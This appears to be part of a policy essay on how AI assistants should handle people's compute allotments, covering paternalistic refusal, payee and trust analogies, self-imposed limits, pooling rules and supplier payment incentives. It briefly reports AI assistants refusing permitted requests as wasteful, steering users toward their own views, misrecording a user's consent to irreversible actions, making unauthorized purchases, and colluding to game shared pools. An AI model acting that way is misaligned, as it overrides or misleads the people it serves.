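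A simple statistical model could learn one person's limits from 30 to 40 of their own answers, with a median score of 0.79 out of 1 on the rest. But little of what it learned carried over from clothes to hotels. For the one participant who judged every case, scores were at least 0.83 within each domain and about 0.32 between them. An assistant that has learned how someone handles benefit forms may therefore know very little about how much they value a poem. The participants were playing roles, so some of the disagreement may reflect how they read the profiles.

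When an assistant asks the principal to think again, it can steer the conversation toward its own view. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) describes a model whose user leaned toward one of two software designs. The model wrote an excellent argument for that design on request, but argued for the other when the user wanted help deciding. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes users who repeatedly sought an AI's approval for their spending, careers and relationships, and often adopted its standards. An assistant that checks whether every request is wasteful could encourage the same habit.

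A sponsor may also have an interest in what counts as waste. If it has to supply chips for every token that people redeem, each refusal saves it money. A ministry might classify complaints about itself as a poor use of public compute. In a later chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill generally holds that people must be free to advise whatever others are free to do, but he hesitates over advisers, such as keepers of gambling houses, who make a living by encouraging harmful habits. He sees considerable force in the argument for keeping such advisers from influencing people's choices. The same argument applies to a sponsor that benefits when its assistant refuses a request.

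### Payees, trustees and agents

If someone in the United States can't manage their own benefits, Social Security, the public pension and disability program, can pay the money to a *representative payee*. The payee, often a relative, must use it for the beneficiary. A payee has less discretion than an assistant would have if it could refuse whatever it thought wasteful, and several rules govern how the payee uses that discretion.

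The agency must establish that a person needs a representative payee before appointing one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), if an adult's ability to manage their benefits is in question and no court has found them incompetent, the agency keeps paying them directly until it decides. The decision concerns the person's ability to manage money, and one foolish purchase doesn't settle it. Once appointed, the payee must report on the spending when the agency asks and make the records available, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 416.640 Use of benefit payments* (2012). The agency replaces a payee who misuses the money, according to J. J. Keller's *When will we select a new representative payee for you*.

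Spending rules for people who can't manage their own money still leave room for pleasure. The Social Security Administration's *§ 404.2040. Use of benefit payments* counts "personal comfort items" as part of a person's current maintenance, alongside food, shelter, clothing and medical care. In its example, a son manages his mother's $400 a month because the agency has found her unable to do so. He spends $200 on rent and utilities, $60 on food, $55 on a coat and $25 on medical costs, saves $30, and leaves $30 for miscellaneous items. Setting aside the same share of an 80-unit allotment for miscellaneous uses would give the person 6 units a month to spend without having to justify it.

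An assistant that refuses requests for the principal's own good takes on much of a payee's power. It does so without a payee's safeguards unless a public body has reviewed the principal's abilities and can hear complaints and replace the assistant.

Someone who leaves money in a *spendthrift trust* protects the beneficiary from a different mistake by forbidding them to sell or give away the right to future payments. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law for American states reprinted by the legal publisher CALI, the spendthrift provision must also keep creditors from reaching the money before the beneficiary receives it. Once the trustee has paid the beneficiary, creditors can try to collect, according to the official comment printed by the Colorado Bar Association (2019). The provision doesn't restrict what the beneficiary buys.

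A similar rule for compute would stop a person from selling or pledging next year's tokens but leave this month's tokens under their control. It would prevent the most damaging irreversible decision without anyone having to evaluate poems and inventions. But it would also prevent someone from selling for a good reason, such as to pay for an operation.

An ordinary agent has less power to protect a client than a payee or a trust. Agents must follow lawful instructions, including unwise ones. They can object, and usually they can resign, but they can't keep the client's money and refuse to spend it. The equivalent of resigning for an assistant would be to pass the remaining allotment and the files to another provider. If there is no other provider, resigning leaves the person with nothing, so the assistant has a strong reason to object and then comply.

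### What poor households do with cash

Some supporters of refusal may assume that people with very little tend to waste it. Governments have similarly long worried that recipients of cash aid will spend it on alcohol or tobacco. Theory doesn't settle whether they will. The World Bank's *Cash transfers and temptation goods* explains that people with more income may buy more of most things, but a transfer can also change who controls the household's money, or come with a message about what it is for.

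The evidence on how people spend cash transfers is reassuring. In *Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods*, Evans and Popova reviewed 19 studies that measured spending on temptation goods and 11 that surveyed recipients about it, with data from Latin America, Africa and Asia. Almost all found either no significant effect or a significant decrease. Two found a significant increase, but both increases were small and neither study was an experiment.

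People might regret buying things other than alcohol and tobacco, and nobody has tracked how poor people use a compute allotment. Compulsive chatbot use could follow a different pattern. But the review undermines a general presumption that recipients need supervision. Requiring an assistant to question every holder's choices would burden many people to restrain a few.

A use-only allotment is already aid in kind. Dworkin doesn't count a subsidy in kind as interference with liberty, even if the giver chose it because recipients might spend cash on the wrong things. By giving compute instead of cash, the sponsor has already prevented the holder from spending the aid on whisky, food or rent. An assistant that refused some uses of the compute would further restrict a benefit that the holder is supposed to be free to use.

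### Four requests

A widower asks his assistant to use all 80 of this month's units on an elegy for his wife. The assistant could write a competent poem with one unit, which is enough if he only wants a finished poem. But he may want to go through her letters, try thirty openings and talk about their years together, in which case the longer process is what he is asking for. The assistant can write one draft, tell him how little it used, and ask how he would like to continue. It should also tell him that using all 80 units will leave him with none until next month, and mention any deadline it knows about.

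Grief can cloud his judgment, but it is also why the poem matters to him. Spreading the work over a week or two gives him time to reconsider without anyone refusing him. If he still wants to use the whole allotment, the assistant should do the work as well as it can. Refusing would be much closer to Dworkin's example of banning mountaineering, which can take away something central to a person's life, than to his example of requiring seat belts, which is a minor restriction.

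After nine failed designs for a machine that runs for ever without fuel, a retired machinist asks for a tenth. Such a machine contradicts the conservation of energy, so the chance of success is effectively zero, and no value he places on success can justify the attempt. The nine failures alone would not make another attempt foolish. If the assistant knew nothing else about a task, Laplace's rule of succession would give the tenth try a 1 in 11 chance of success.

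The machinist resembles Feinberg's patient who insists that the drug is harmless, so a soft paternalist could defend a refusal. Mill's best-known example suggests a milder response. A passer-by may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. The assistant has time to warn the machinist, and it can use about one unit of compute to show him where his latest design loses energy. It must not tell him that any version will work. If he accepts this and still wants the drawings because he enjoys the puzzle, his aim is achievable, and the assistant should help. If he rejects the physics, it can suggest a monthly cap on the project's compute, and then work within whatever amount he chooses.

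The third person talks to her assistant until three in the morning most nights and runs out of tokens by the tenth of the month. During the day, she says she wants to stop. Dworkin distinguishes people who give something too much weight from people who don't act on their own preferences, as when he neglects his seat belt while agreeing that he ought to wear it. He finds interference much easier to justify for the second group. What she says during the day is good evidence of what she wants, so the assistant should remind her of it and offer to enforce a limit.

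The hour of a request proves very little by itself. A nurse on night shifts or a father with a newborn may be awake at three in the morning for good reasons. If the user has never expressed regret, the assistant can show the balance and mention that limits are available, but it shouldn't diagnose a compulsion.

Finally, suppose a father who has used up his own allotment tells the assistant to use his daughter's to edit his holiday videos. Here the assistant should refuse because the allotment is hers, not because the request is wasteful. Mill argues that a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his family should be blamed for failing them, not for being extravagant. He would be just as much at fault, Mill says, if he had put the money into a sensible investment. Similarly, the father would have no better claim to his daughter's tokens if he wanted them for a promising business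 plan. The refusal isn't paternalistic, because it protects her and not him.

Some uses of a daughter's tokens would benefit both her and her father. Social Security's rules let a payee spend a beneficiary's money on rent, so by analogy the father might be allowed to use her tokens to apply for the job that pays the family's rent, provided enough are left for her own needs. The assistant's position is weaker if the tokens are his and she merely relies on them for tutoring. It can tell him what she would lose, but it can't rule on her claim as a court could. Even the exception that lets children reach money in a spendthrift trust requires a judgment or court order for support, and *Spendthrift Trust Clauses and Kansas Divorces* notes that Kansas left that exception out of its version of the code.

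### Limits the principal sets in advance

The woman who talks until three may want her assistant to refuse her. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knows the Sirens' song will change his mind. Dworkin thinks the sailors are entitled to ignore his pleas, since he wanted to guard against that change of mind. People already use software this way. *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on tools for limiting screen time, gives the example of a user who installs a browser extension that locks them out of Facebook after 30 minutes a day.

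Mill is warier of promises people make to themselves. He trusts people's judgment less when they decide irrevocably what will be best for them far in the future, and he would not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. A limit on compute should therefore be easy to reconsider, but not at the moment of temptation. She might allow herself 10 units between midnight and six, with any change taking effect at noon the next day. The limit would lapse after three months unless she renewed it.

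Suppose she asks for more at two in the morning. If she wants to go on chatting, the assistant should hold her to the limit and remind her when she can change it. If she has just found an eviction notice with a nine o'clock deadline, the limit wasn't meant to apply. But someone who badly wants to continue can invent an emergency, so she could set aside another 5 units in advance that she can use at any hour by giving a reason. A false excuse would then waste at most 5 units, while she could lose her flat if the assistant wrongly refused her in a real emergency.

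Stricter limits aren't always better. Users may rebel against a tool that controls them too tightly, and someone who abandons a limit is less protected than someone with a looser one. Designers of these tools therefore look for what *SwitchTube* calls a "Goldilocks" level of enforcement.

The assistant also has to remember what she agreed to. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete a minor file without checking first. The agent saves a note that this user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions", which the user never said. The assistant could broaden a limit in the same way, recording "stop me chatting after midnight" as "she wants to use less". It should store her exact words, the date and the expiry, and let her read the entry.

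A numerical limit is easier to enforce than a general wish to be careful. Shimizu and colleagues tested sixteen models with a stated price ceiling. When an otherwise suitable item cost 20% more than the ceiling, the models bought it in only 0.4% of cases. Even models that always bought the item when it was priced below the ceiling stopped. Written personal rules about when to ask worked less well, reducing the rate of unauthorized purchases from 39–87%, depending on the model, to 11–48%.

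Even when a separate program enforces a limit, a call to the model can exceed it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that the program gets the token count for a call only after the call has finished. It can block the next call but can't stop one that is running over. If a single call can use up to 3 units, the program has to block new calls once she has used more than 7 of her 10.

This assumes she chose the limit. If a sponsor turns on a midnight cap by default, she never committed to it, and she should be able to remove it at two in the morning without waiting until noon.

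## Whether assistants should pool their principals' allotments

Pooling means combining several people's allotments so that each can draw on the total under agreed rules. It can get more out of the same compute, since one person may run out for the month while another has tokens about to expire. But an assistant that lends its principal's tokens is using that person's only asset for somebody else. If the allotment is use-only, the sponsor also has to permit the lending.

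### Shared work and large jobs

One piece of work can sometimes serve many people. Suppose 200 tenants with the same lease each want it checked. In the earlier example of three jobs, a lease check had a 75% chance of success with 20 units (20,000 tokens) and a 90% chance with 80. Separate 20-unit checks would use 4,000 units in total. A shared 80-unit check, plus one unit per tenant for details such as the rent and the dates, would use only 280, so each tenant would get a better check for 1.4 units instead of 20.

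Sharing also justifies more work on the lease. Going from 40 units to 80 is worth 0.25 per unit to one tenant, but 50 per unit to all 200 together. But if the assistant misses a clause, it misses it for everyone. A second 80-unit check would take only 0.4 units from each tenant, so the group should probably have one.

Other jobs are too large for any single allotment. Reading the 200 pages from the landlord's lawyer would take about 130 units, and the woman in the earlier example had 80. Ten tenants in dispute with the same landlord could each contribute 13 units to have the documents read.

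Tenants who combine also stand a better chance against an opponent with more at stake than any one of them. Suppose ten tenants each have a deposit worth 250 in dispute over the same clause, and the first case will settle the others. The landlord has 2,500 at stake in a case that is worth 250 to the tenant who brings it. In the contest model used earlier, if a unit is an equal sacrifice for both sides, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined stakes. One tenant alone would win 1 time in 11, while ten tenants fighting together would have as much at stake as the landlord and win half the time.

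### Pooling as insurance

People's needs also peak at different times, so a pool can work like insurance. Suppose a person needs 100 units in an average month, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much her needs vary) of 60, and that her needs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. To have enough in 95% of months, she needs

100 + 1.645 × 60 ≈ 199 units.

In a pool of *n* people, busy and quiet months partly cancel out. If the correlation between any two members' needs is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the average need is

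60 × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*).

For 100 people with unrelated needs, the standard deviation of the average need per person is 6 units, so each person needs only 100 + 1.645 × 6 ≈ 110 units. If the correlation between their needs is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 43 units, and each person needs about 170.

| Members | Units each, unrelated needs | Units each, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
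| 1 | 199 | 199 |
| 10 | 131 | 173 |
| 100 | 110 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 103 | 170 |

Most of the gain from pooling comes from the first ten members. When needs are correlated, adding more members hardly helps, because they run short at the same time.

The holder of an allotment can't choose its size, so how often a fixed amount runs out also matters. With 110 units a month, a person on her own would run short in 43% of months, while a pool of 100 people with unrelated needs would run short in 5%. If their needs had a correlation of 0.5, the pool would run short in 41% of months, although the average shortfall would be about 12 units, compared with about 19 for one person alone.

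Nobody has measured how much people's compute needs vary. The nearest evidence comes from business computing. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) analysed records from Google and the database company Snowflake, and found that the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average for 40 to 70% of users. A standard deviation of 60 is therefore plausible, but the bell curve is a rough fit, since it implies negative needs in about 5% of months. People probably have many months of low need and a few of very high need, in which case small pools would be less reliable than the table suggests.

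Shared work needs people with the same problem, so two hundred tenants of one landlord make a good group for checking a lease. They make a poor group for insurance, which works best among people with different lives, because a wave of eviction notices would hit them all in the same week. A person might do best to join her neighbours for particular jobs and a much wider pool for emergencies.

If a person's compute units expire, lending them to a pool that will give her units back later may be her only way to save compute from a quiet month for a busy one.

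### Four ways to share

A pool needs a rule for dividing the compute when members want more than there is. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) compares several rules using a small example, which I give here with the amounts multiplied by ten. Ana, Ben and Carla each have 10 units a month, which expire if nobody uses them. Ana and Ben want 20 units every month. Carla wants none for two months and 60 in the third.

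With *equal shares*, each member can use only her or his own 10 units. Carla's first 20 units expire.

*Max-min fairness* makes the smallest share as large as possible. A program gives everyone the same amount until somebody has enough, then divides the rest among those who still want more. Ana and Ben each get 15 units a month for the first two months. In the third month all three want more than 10, so each gets 10. Each month's division doesn't depend on earlier months, so Carla gets nothing back for the 20 units she gave up.

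*Karma*, the system that Vuppalapati and colleagues designed, keeps track of past use with credits. The pool first chooses what fraction of each allotment to guarantee. With a guarantee of one half, it works like this:

1. Each member can always use 5 units. The other 15 go into the pool, along with any guaranteed units that their owner doesn't want.
2. Each member earns 5 credits a month for the half that went into the pool, and another credit for each unwanted guaranteed unit that somebody borrows.
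3. Borrowing a unit costs one credit.
4. When the pool is short, the member with the most credits borrows first.

All three start with the same large number of credits. After two months, Carla has 30 more than Ana or Ben. In the third month, she gets her own 5 units and all 15 in the pool, while Ana and Ben get 5 each. She would get all 30 units that month if the pool guaranteed nothing, and only 10 if it guaranteed whole allotments.

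*LendRecoup*, Zahedi and Freeman's own rule, first meets each member's needs up to her allotment plus her credits or minus her debts. Anything left goes to the members who have so far received the least relative to their allotments. By the third month, Carla has lent 20 units and Ana and Ben have each borrowed 10, so she is entitled to 30 units and they are entitled to none.

| Rule | Ana's total | Ben's total | Carla's total | Expired |
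|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Max-min fairness | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Karma, half guaranteed | 35 | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| LendRecoup | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

### What each rule guarantees

Three properties matter most to someone deciding whether to join a pool. The pool has the *sharing incentive* if every member does at least as well in it as they would alone. It is *efficient* if no unit goes unused while a member wants it. It rewards *honest reporting* if no member can get more by misstating their needs.

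| Rule | Sharing incentive | Efficient | Honest reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Yes | No | Yes |
| Max-min fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Karma, less than the whole allotment guaranteed | No | Yes | No |
| LendRecoup | Yes | Yes | Only within a single round |

Karma can leave a member worse off even if she never uses more than her own allotment. Suppose Ana and Ben each have an allotment of 10 units a month and form a pool that guarantees them half of it. In the first month, Ana wants 10 units and Ben wants none. In the second, Ana wants 10 and Ben wants 20. Alone, Ana would get 20 units over the two months. Under Karma, she starts the second month with 10 fewer credits than Ben, so he gets 15 units and she gets 5. She loses 5 units because Ben used none in the first month, even though she didn't need his spare units. Under LendRecoup, Ben earns no credit for units that nobody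 needed, and Ana gets her full 10 in both months.

Zahedi and Freeman also simulated pools of 50 users over 500 rounds, with demands taken from Google's 2011 computing records. Under Karma, about 36% of users got less than they would have alone, though even the worst-off user typically got 96% as much. Under LendRecoup and max-min fairness, no user got less. All the pooled rules put the same total compute to use, so they differed only in who got it.

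Max-min fairness is the only rule with all three guarantees, but it can treat someone like Carla badly for years. Zahedi and Freeman prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Under any rule that treats members alike, is efficient and gives lenders priority in getting their units back, somebody can sometimes gain by lying. In their proof, a member who hides her need for one unit in the first of five rounds ends up with 4.5 units instead of 4, because going without early earns her credit for later.

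The sharing incentive is also a weaker guarantee than it seems. Under LendRecoup, Ana gets 30 units in total, as she would alone, but none in the third month. If her eviction hearing is that month, she would be better off outside the pool. In the mathematics, a needed unit has the same value every month, which is reasonable for a company's data processing but not for a person's legal troubles. A pool for people with few other assets should therefore guarantee everyone some compute each month, even if lenders wait longer for repayment.

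### Bidding with karma

If a pool prioritized urgent needs by asking members how urgent theirs were, every member would have a reason to exaggerate. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem that, for one-off decisions made without money, any rule that is always efficient and never lets anyone gain by lying amounts to picking a person at random and giving them their way. Max-min fairness avoids this result only because it assumes that every needed unit matters equally.

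One way to avoid this problem is to allocate the resource repeatedly. In a karma economy (a broader idea than the Karma system above), members bid for a resource with tokens that they can't buy or sell. Elokda and colleagues use the example of a fast lane on a busy road. Drivers bid karma for a place each day, and the highest bidders get in and spend karma, which the system shares among all the drivers at the end of the day. Someone who bids high every day soon runs out, so it makes sense to save karma for the mornings when the fast lane matters most.

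In the simplest version, each driver has one token to use on either of two days, the lane has room for half of the drivers, and each driver has a 50% chance of being in a hurry on any day. If a place in the lane is worth more than three times as much to a driver in a hurry as to one who isn't, the best strategy on the first day is to bid only when in a hurry, whatever the other drivers do. If the difference is smaller, this strategy is still best as long as the others follow it too.

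Members can't trade karma for money because those with money could then buy priority. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) raises this objection to tradable credits, even though people who give way would at least be paid. In a compute pool, the poorest members would be the most likely to sell their priority, and might have none left when they needed it.

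### How food banks bid for food

The best evidence that an artificial currency can work over many years comes from Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States. Prendergast (2017) helped design the currency system and describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*. Until 2005, food banks waited in a queue, and Feeding America offered the next one in line whatever truckload came next. It offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, which already had a warehouse full of them. A food bank that refused a load lost its place in the queue, just as if it had accepted.

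Food banks now bid for truckloads twice a day with a currency called shares, which they can save but can't exchange for money. Those serving more poor people get more shares, and every night the charity redistributes the shares spent that day by the same measure. Several rules protect small food banks. Bids are sealed, so nobody gains by watching the auction until the last minute. Two or more food banks can bid together and split a truckload. The smaller ones can also borrow shares without interest, repaying with at least half of the new shares they receive each night.

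The prices showed the charity needs it had not known about. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because most food banks already had plenty of produce from local donors. Food banks with little food bought large amounts of the cheaper kinds, while better-supplied ones bought smaller amounts of cereal and pasta.

Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022) estimates that the reallocation made the food worth 21% more, or $115 million a year. Small food banks obtained 72% more food per client than large ones, and donations rose by more than 100 million pounds. In *Choice by Design*, Altmann simulates the old queue using bidding records from 2014 to 2017 and estimates that the gain from the new system was equivalent to 32.7% more food, with 88% of food banks better off on average. Nearly half of that gain came from offering many loads at once, which let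 food banks compare them. A compute pool could similarly collect non-urgent requests and decide on them together once or twice a day.

The system still can't produce food that nobody has donated. In November 2025, a food bank in Missouri tried to get baby formula during a government shutdown. It won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares, but the formula went for 40,000, more than the food bank had in its account (Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025)).

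Prendergast attributes much of the success to two conditions. So much food arrives every day that a food bank can wait for what it wants, and food banks expect to be bidding for years, so saving shares makes sense. A tenant with a hearing on Thursday can't wait for a day when bids are lower. Food banks also get about three quarters of their food from other sources, while a person with only an allotment has nothing else. Food banks have professional staff to make their bids, and they accepted Feeding America's offer to bid for them only when a director was on holiday. In a compute pool, assistants would presumably make nearly all the bids, so their principals would give up a decision that food bank directors chose to keep.

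### A small cooperative: co/core

People have begun to share compute on a small scale. In June 2026, the software company Graze announced co/core, a cooperative whose members run open AI models for one another on their own computers. Graze says it started the project after a US export-control order led to the worldwide shutdown of two Anthropic models, which made the company wonder whether AI could run on machines that no single institution can switch off.

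The CoCore cooperative gives each new user a million tokens. When a member spends tokens, 95% go to the owner of the computer that did the work. The cooperative distributes the other 5% to active members each month. There are also weekly token refreshes, according to Silicon Florist's *Another swing at collaborative compute comes in the form of CoCore*.

co/core pools equipment, which people living on an allotment may not have, and its monthly dividend would do little for someone without a computer to share. If 100 members each spend 100,000 tokens in a month, the cooperative keeps 500,000 of the 10 million total and returns 5,000 to each member. A member without a suitable machine therefore recovers 5% of what she spends and depends on the starting grant and the refreshes for the rest.

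The project is also tiny. It had 32 followers when it launched on Product Hunt, a website for new products, and by late July 44 users had starred Graze's code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Graze calls the project an experiment and runs the only exchange. It also warns people not to trust the project with confidential work, which rules out much of what a tenant or a benefits claimant would need. According to Silicon Florist, an earlier company in Portland, Oregon, with a similar idea ran out of money in 2014.

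### What the assistant may do unasked

An assistant should be free to look for ways to save compute that don't commit its principal to anything. It can check whether a tenants' group has already published an analysis of her lease. It can also tell her that a pool exists and what she might gain from it, which its duty to keep her informed arguably requires. If a supplier notices that 200 customers have uploaded the same lease, it can ask each of them whether they would like to share one review of it, without telling them who the others are.

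If the supplier reuses work it has already done for one tenant, it should charge the next tenant only for the new work, because its duty to account for a client's property means it may not keep the saving.

An assistant needs its principal's permission to lend her units, even if the terms are excellent. The units are hers, and the assistant can't be sure that she won't need them. Current models predict poorly how much compute a task will take, let alone how much a person will need in three weeks. A good sharing rule would return the units later, but that doesn't help her if she needs them sooner.

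Asking about every loan would waste her time and tokens. The assistant could ask once, while she still has plenty of units, for a standing permission with limits. She might agree to lend up to 20 units a month, keep at least 30, and renew the arrangement every three months. An emergency is a bad time to ask for long-term consent, because someone who has just run out might accept any terms for help that night. The assistant should also explain the rule through an example, such as Ana's empty third month, because few people would guess from "fair sharing" that they could go a month without compute.

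Consent to lend units doesn't cover sharing the work itself. A check of a standard lease contains little personal information, but a letter about one tenant's arrears contains a lot. The assistant should keep the common part separate from the personal details, and ask the tenant before passing on anything that could identify her.

### Privacy, free riding and leaving

The amounts members request can reveal private information even if they give no reasons. If a member's requests jump from 5 units a week to 50 just after an eviction notice, anyone who sees the figures can guess why. An ordinary program can apply all four sharing rules using only the amount each person wants, so nobody needs to know the reason. The program should show each member only their own balance and the pool's total.

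Keeping the reasons private makes it harder to catch people who take advantage of the pool. If 100 people share one total without credits, a member who uses an extra unit bears only a hundredth of the loss. In the three-job example, the woman would stop at 80 units if she bore the full shadow price of about 2.75 per unit. At a hundredth of that price, it would make sense for her to use 80 units on each job, or 240 in total. Credits largely remove this temptation because each unit she borrows reduces what she can have later.

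Credits don't prevent free riding on shared work. Once 199 tenants have contributed units to a lease check, the 200th can read a neighbour's copy without contributing. The group can ignore this when each share is only 1.4 units, and a tenant with no units left should probably get the result anyway. For a larger job, the members could agree to start only once enough of them have promised units.

Members also have to be able to leave the pool, and a borrower may have good reason to. After two months under LendRecoup, Ana owes 10 units and would get none in the third month. If she leaves, she has her own 10 again, and Carla loses units she was counting on. But making Ana repay the whole debt at once would leave her with nothing. A pool could adapt the food banks' rule for repaying credit and take no more than half of a departing member's allotment each month until she has repaid. Ana would give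 up 5 units a month for two months. A member who has lent more than she has borrowed should be able to leave and collect what the pool owes her over a similar period.

### One assistant for many people

If one assistant serves all the members, it can't be fully loyal to each of them when the pool runs short, because every unit it obtains for Ana is one that Carla doesn't get. The members can avoid most of this conflict by agreeing on the sharing rule in advance and having an ordinary program apply it. Each person's own assistant then reports her needs and argues only for her.

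One assistant may be enough for a shared job as long as the members want the same thing. The tenants' interests could diverge if, for example, the landlord offered to return 50 of the deposits in full in exchange for dropping the case. Accepting would be good for those 50 tenants and bad for the rest. The shared assistant should tell everyone about the offer, if it is free to do so, and let each tenant's own assistant advise on whether to accept.

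An assistant that serves many members also has unusual opportunities to cheat. Vuppalapati and colleagues studied the version of Karma with no guaranteed share and found that nobody gains by exaggerating their needs, even in a group. A member acting alone can gain up to 50% by understating their needs, but only if they know everyone's future needs. A wrong guess could leave a member of a 100-person pool with as little as 1/51 of what they would have received by reporting honestly, so ordinary members would be foolish to try. But an assistant that keeps the calendars of half the pool would know a good deal about future needs, and members who collude can gain more than one acting alone, up to double what they would receive honestly. This is another reason to keep members' assistants separate and to stop them from exchanging information about needs.

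Assistants could also collude in auctions by agreeing not to bid against one another. Feeding America allows joint bids, in which members openly share one truckload. A compute pool could likewise let members combine openly for a job but forbid secret agreements about who will bid. Fake accounts are less of a worry than in most online systems, because every member has to bring a real allotment.

### Should pooling be the default?

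The opposing view is that people with little should be in a pool unless they opt out. They have the most to lose by running short, and someone facing eviction is unlikely to have compared sharing rules the month before. A pool that people must choose to join may also attract mainly those who expect to need a lot, so it would have few spare units when they ask for them. Waiting for each person's consent could therefore deprive everyone of a pool that nearly all would have wanted.

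This is a good argument for a government or another accountable sponsor to consider automatic membership, but a weaker one for letting an assistant enrol people on its own initiative. A sponsor can publish the rules, hear complaints and guarantee everyone a minimum, while an assistant that enrols its principal exposes her to risks she doesn't know about.

A credit-based pool also has limited value for the worst off, because it evens out good and bad months rather than lasting differences in need. A man whose illness raises his needs to 140 units every month will never have much to lend, so he soon runs out of credit and gets only his own allotment plus whatever nobody else wants. The pool could let him keep borrowing without repaying, but then other members would do worse than they would alone and might leave. Feeding America deals with lasting differences in need by giving more shares to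 food banks in poorer areas. Similarly, a sponsor could give larger allotments to people with lasting needs and leave the pool to handle month-to-month changes.

The case for automatic membership is strongest for units that would otherwise expire, since the owner loses almost nothing by lending them. But a pool limited to those units would achieve little if every allotment expired on the last day of the month, because all the members would have leftovers at the same time. A sponsor could fix this by staggering the renewal dates, so that members in the middle of their month could use units that others were about to lose.

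## How the way compute is paid for affects how much is used

How a supplier is paid for compute affects how much work it wants its assistant to do. A supplier paid per token gains from long jobs, while one paid a flat sum per person gains from short jobs and cheaper models. A sponsor that keeps the money for unspent allotments gains when people don't use them.

These interests can influence an assistant even if it has no information about them. Its supplier decides how long the model reasons by default, when to send a request to a smaller model, and which version to release. If the supplier keeps choosing the settings that earn more, the assistant may gradually shift toward doing longer or shorter work, even though nobody intends to cheat.

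### Services that buyers can't judge

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni gave the name "credence goods" to services whose buyers can't tell, even afterwards, how much they needed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use the example of a car mechanic, who knows better than the customer which repair the car needs. The mechanic can do that repair or take advantage of the customer's ignorance. Economists distinguish three faults, and an AI supplier could commit any of them:

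- *Overtreatment* is doing more than the customer needs, such as checking a lease a third time when another check is very unlikely to find anything.
- *Undertreatment* is doing too little to solve the problem, such as giving a difficult benefits appeal to a small model.
- *Overcharging* is billing for work that nobody did, such as tokens the model never produced, or a large model's price for a small model's answer.

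A driver has some protection when a mechanic repairs her car, because she can ask to see the old part and she knows if the car still won't start. But someone who loses a benefits appeal can't tell whether the assistant did too little or the case was hopeless.

### One appeal under three payment schemes

In the earlier example of three jobs, a woman with 80 units did best by putting 40 of them into her benefits appeal. Suppose a unit costs the supplier 8 cents to produce. The table compares a supplier that charges 10 cents a unit, a supplier that receives a flat $5 for the appeal, and a sponsor that has set aside $8 for her allotment and keeps any of it she doesn't use.

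| Units used | Chance of success | Profit at 10 cents a unit | Profit from a flat $5 | Money the sponsor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $0 | $5.00 | $8.00 |
| 10 | 30% | $0.20 | $4.20 | $7.00 |
| 20 | 45% | $0.40 | $3.40 | $6.00 |
| 40 | 60% | $0.80 | $1.80 | $4.00 |
| 80 | 70% | $1.60 | −$1.40 | $0 |

Neither the supplier nor the sponsor does best at 40 units. If the supplier charges by the unit, it doubles its profit by going on to 80, which leaves the user nothing for her lease or her job letter. If it is paid a flat sum, it earns almost twice as much by stopping at 20. The sponsor keeps the most if she never appeals.

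Under Frazier's Token Floor, if the US Treasury paid providers only for the tokens people redeemed, providers would gain from long jobs while the Treasury would save money when people used little. These opposing incentives wouldn't necessarily cancel out, because people might face a discouraging application form and then an assistant that works for too long.

A flat sum per person also makes people with large needs unprofitable. If a supplier receives $8 a month for each person, a man whose illness requires 140 units costs it $11.20. The supplier would be better off if he left, and he might leave if the service were slow. South Korea's operators have a similar reason to economize, since they have to run a free service on a fixed supply of chips.

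### What health economists learned about paying hospitals

Medicine has the same problem. Doctors paid a fee for each service have a reason to provide too many services, while doctors paid a lump sum for each patient have a reason to provide too few. Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, modeled how payment methods affect hospital care. They assumed that physicians decide how much care to give and put less weight on patients' benefits than on the hospital's profits. Paying the hospital a fixed amount based on the patient's diagnosis can then lead to too little care, while reimbursing its costs leads to too much. Ellis and McGuire found that a mixture of the two methods was better than either alone under a variety of circumstances.

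The appeal shows roughly how a mixture works. On the woman's scale, each of the first 10 units adds 30, each of the next 10 adds 15, each of the next 20 adds 7.5, and each of the last 40 adds 2.5. Suppose a unit costs 2.75 on the same scale, and the supplier cares about her gains one-fifth as much as its own.

- With a flat sum, the supplier bears the full 2.75 per unit. It stops at 20 units, because a fifth of 7.5 is only 1.5.
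- If the sponsor reimburses all its costs, the supplier uses all 80 units, since each one does her a little good.
- If the sponsor pays a smaller flat sum and reimburses 80% of the costs, the supplier bears 0.55 per unit. It stops at 40, the right amount, because a fifth of 2.5 is 0.5.

The supplier stops at 40 units if it bears between 18% and 55% of its costs. If it cared only a twentieth as much about her gains as about its own, the range would be 5% to 14%. A sponsor would have to guess how much the supplier cares. A supplier that didn't care at all would do no work under any of these mixtures unless it feared losing customers.

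The comparison with medicine is imperfect. Doctors decide case by case and have professional duties to their patients, while an AI company can change one setting for millions of people. A biased setting could therefore do more harm than a biased doctor, but it is also easier to investigate. A researcher can run the same request with more and less compute, whereas nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. A doctor's working hours also limit overtreatment, but a model can write ten times as much with little delay. Insurers often pay for unnecessary tests, while unnecessary AI work uses up the holder's own allotment.

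### Why competition may not prevent overtreatment

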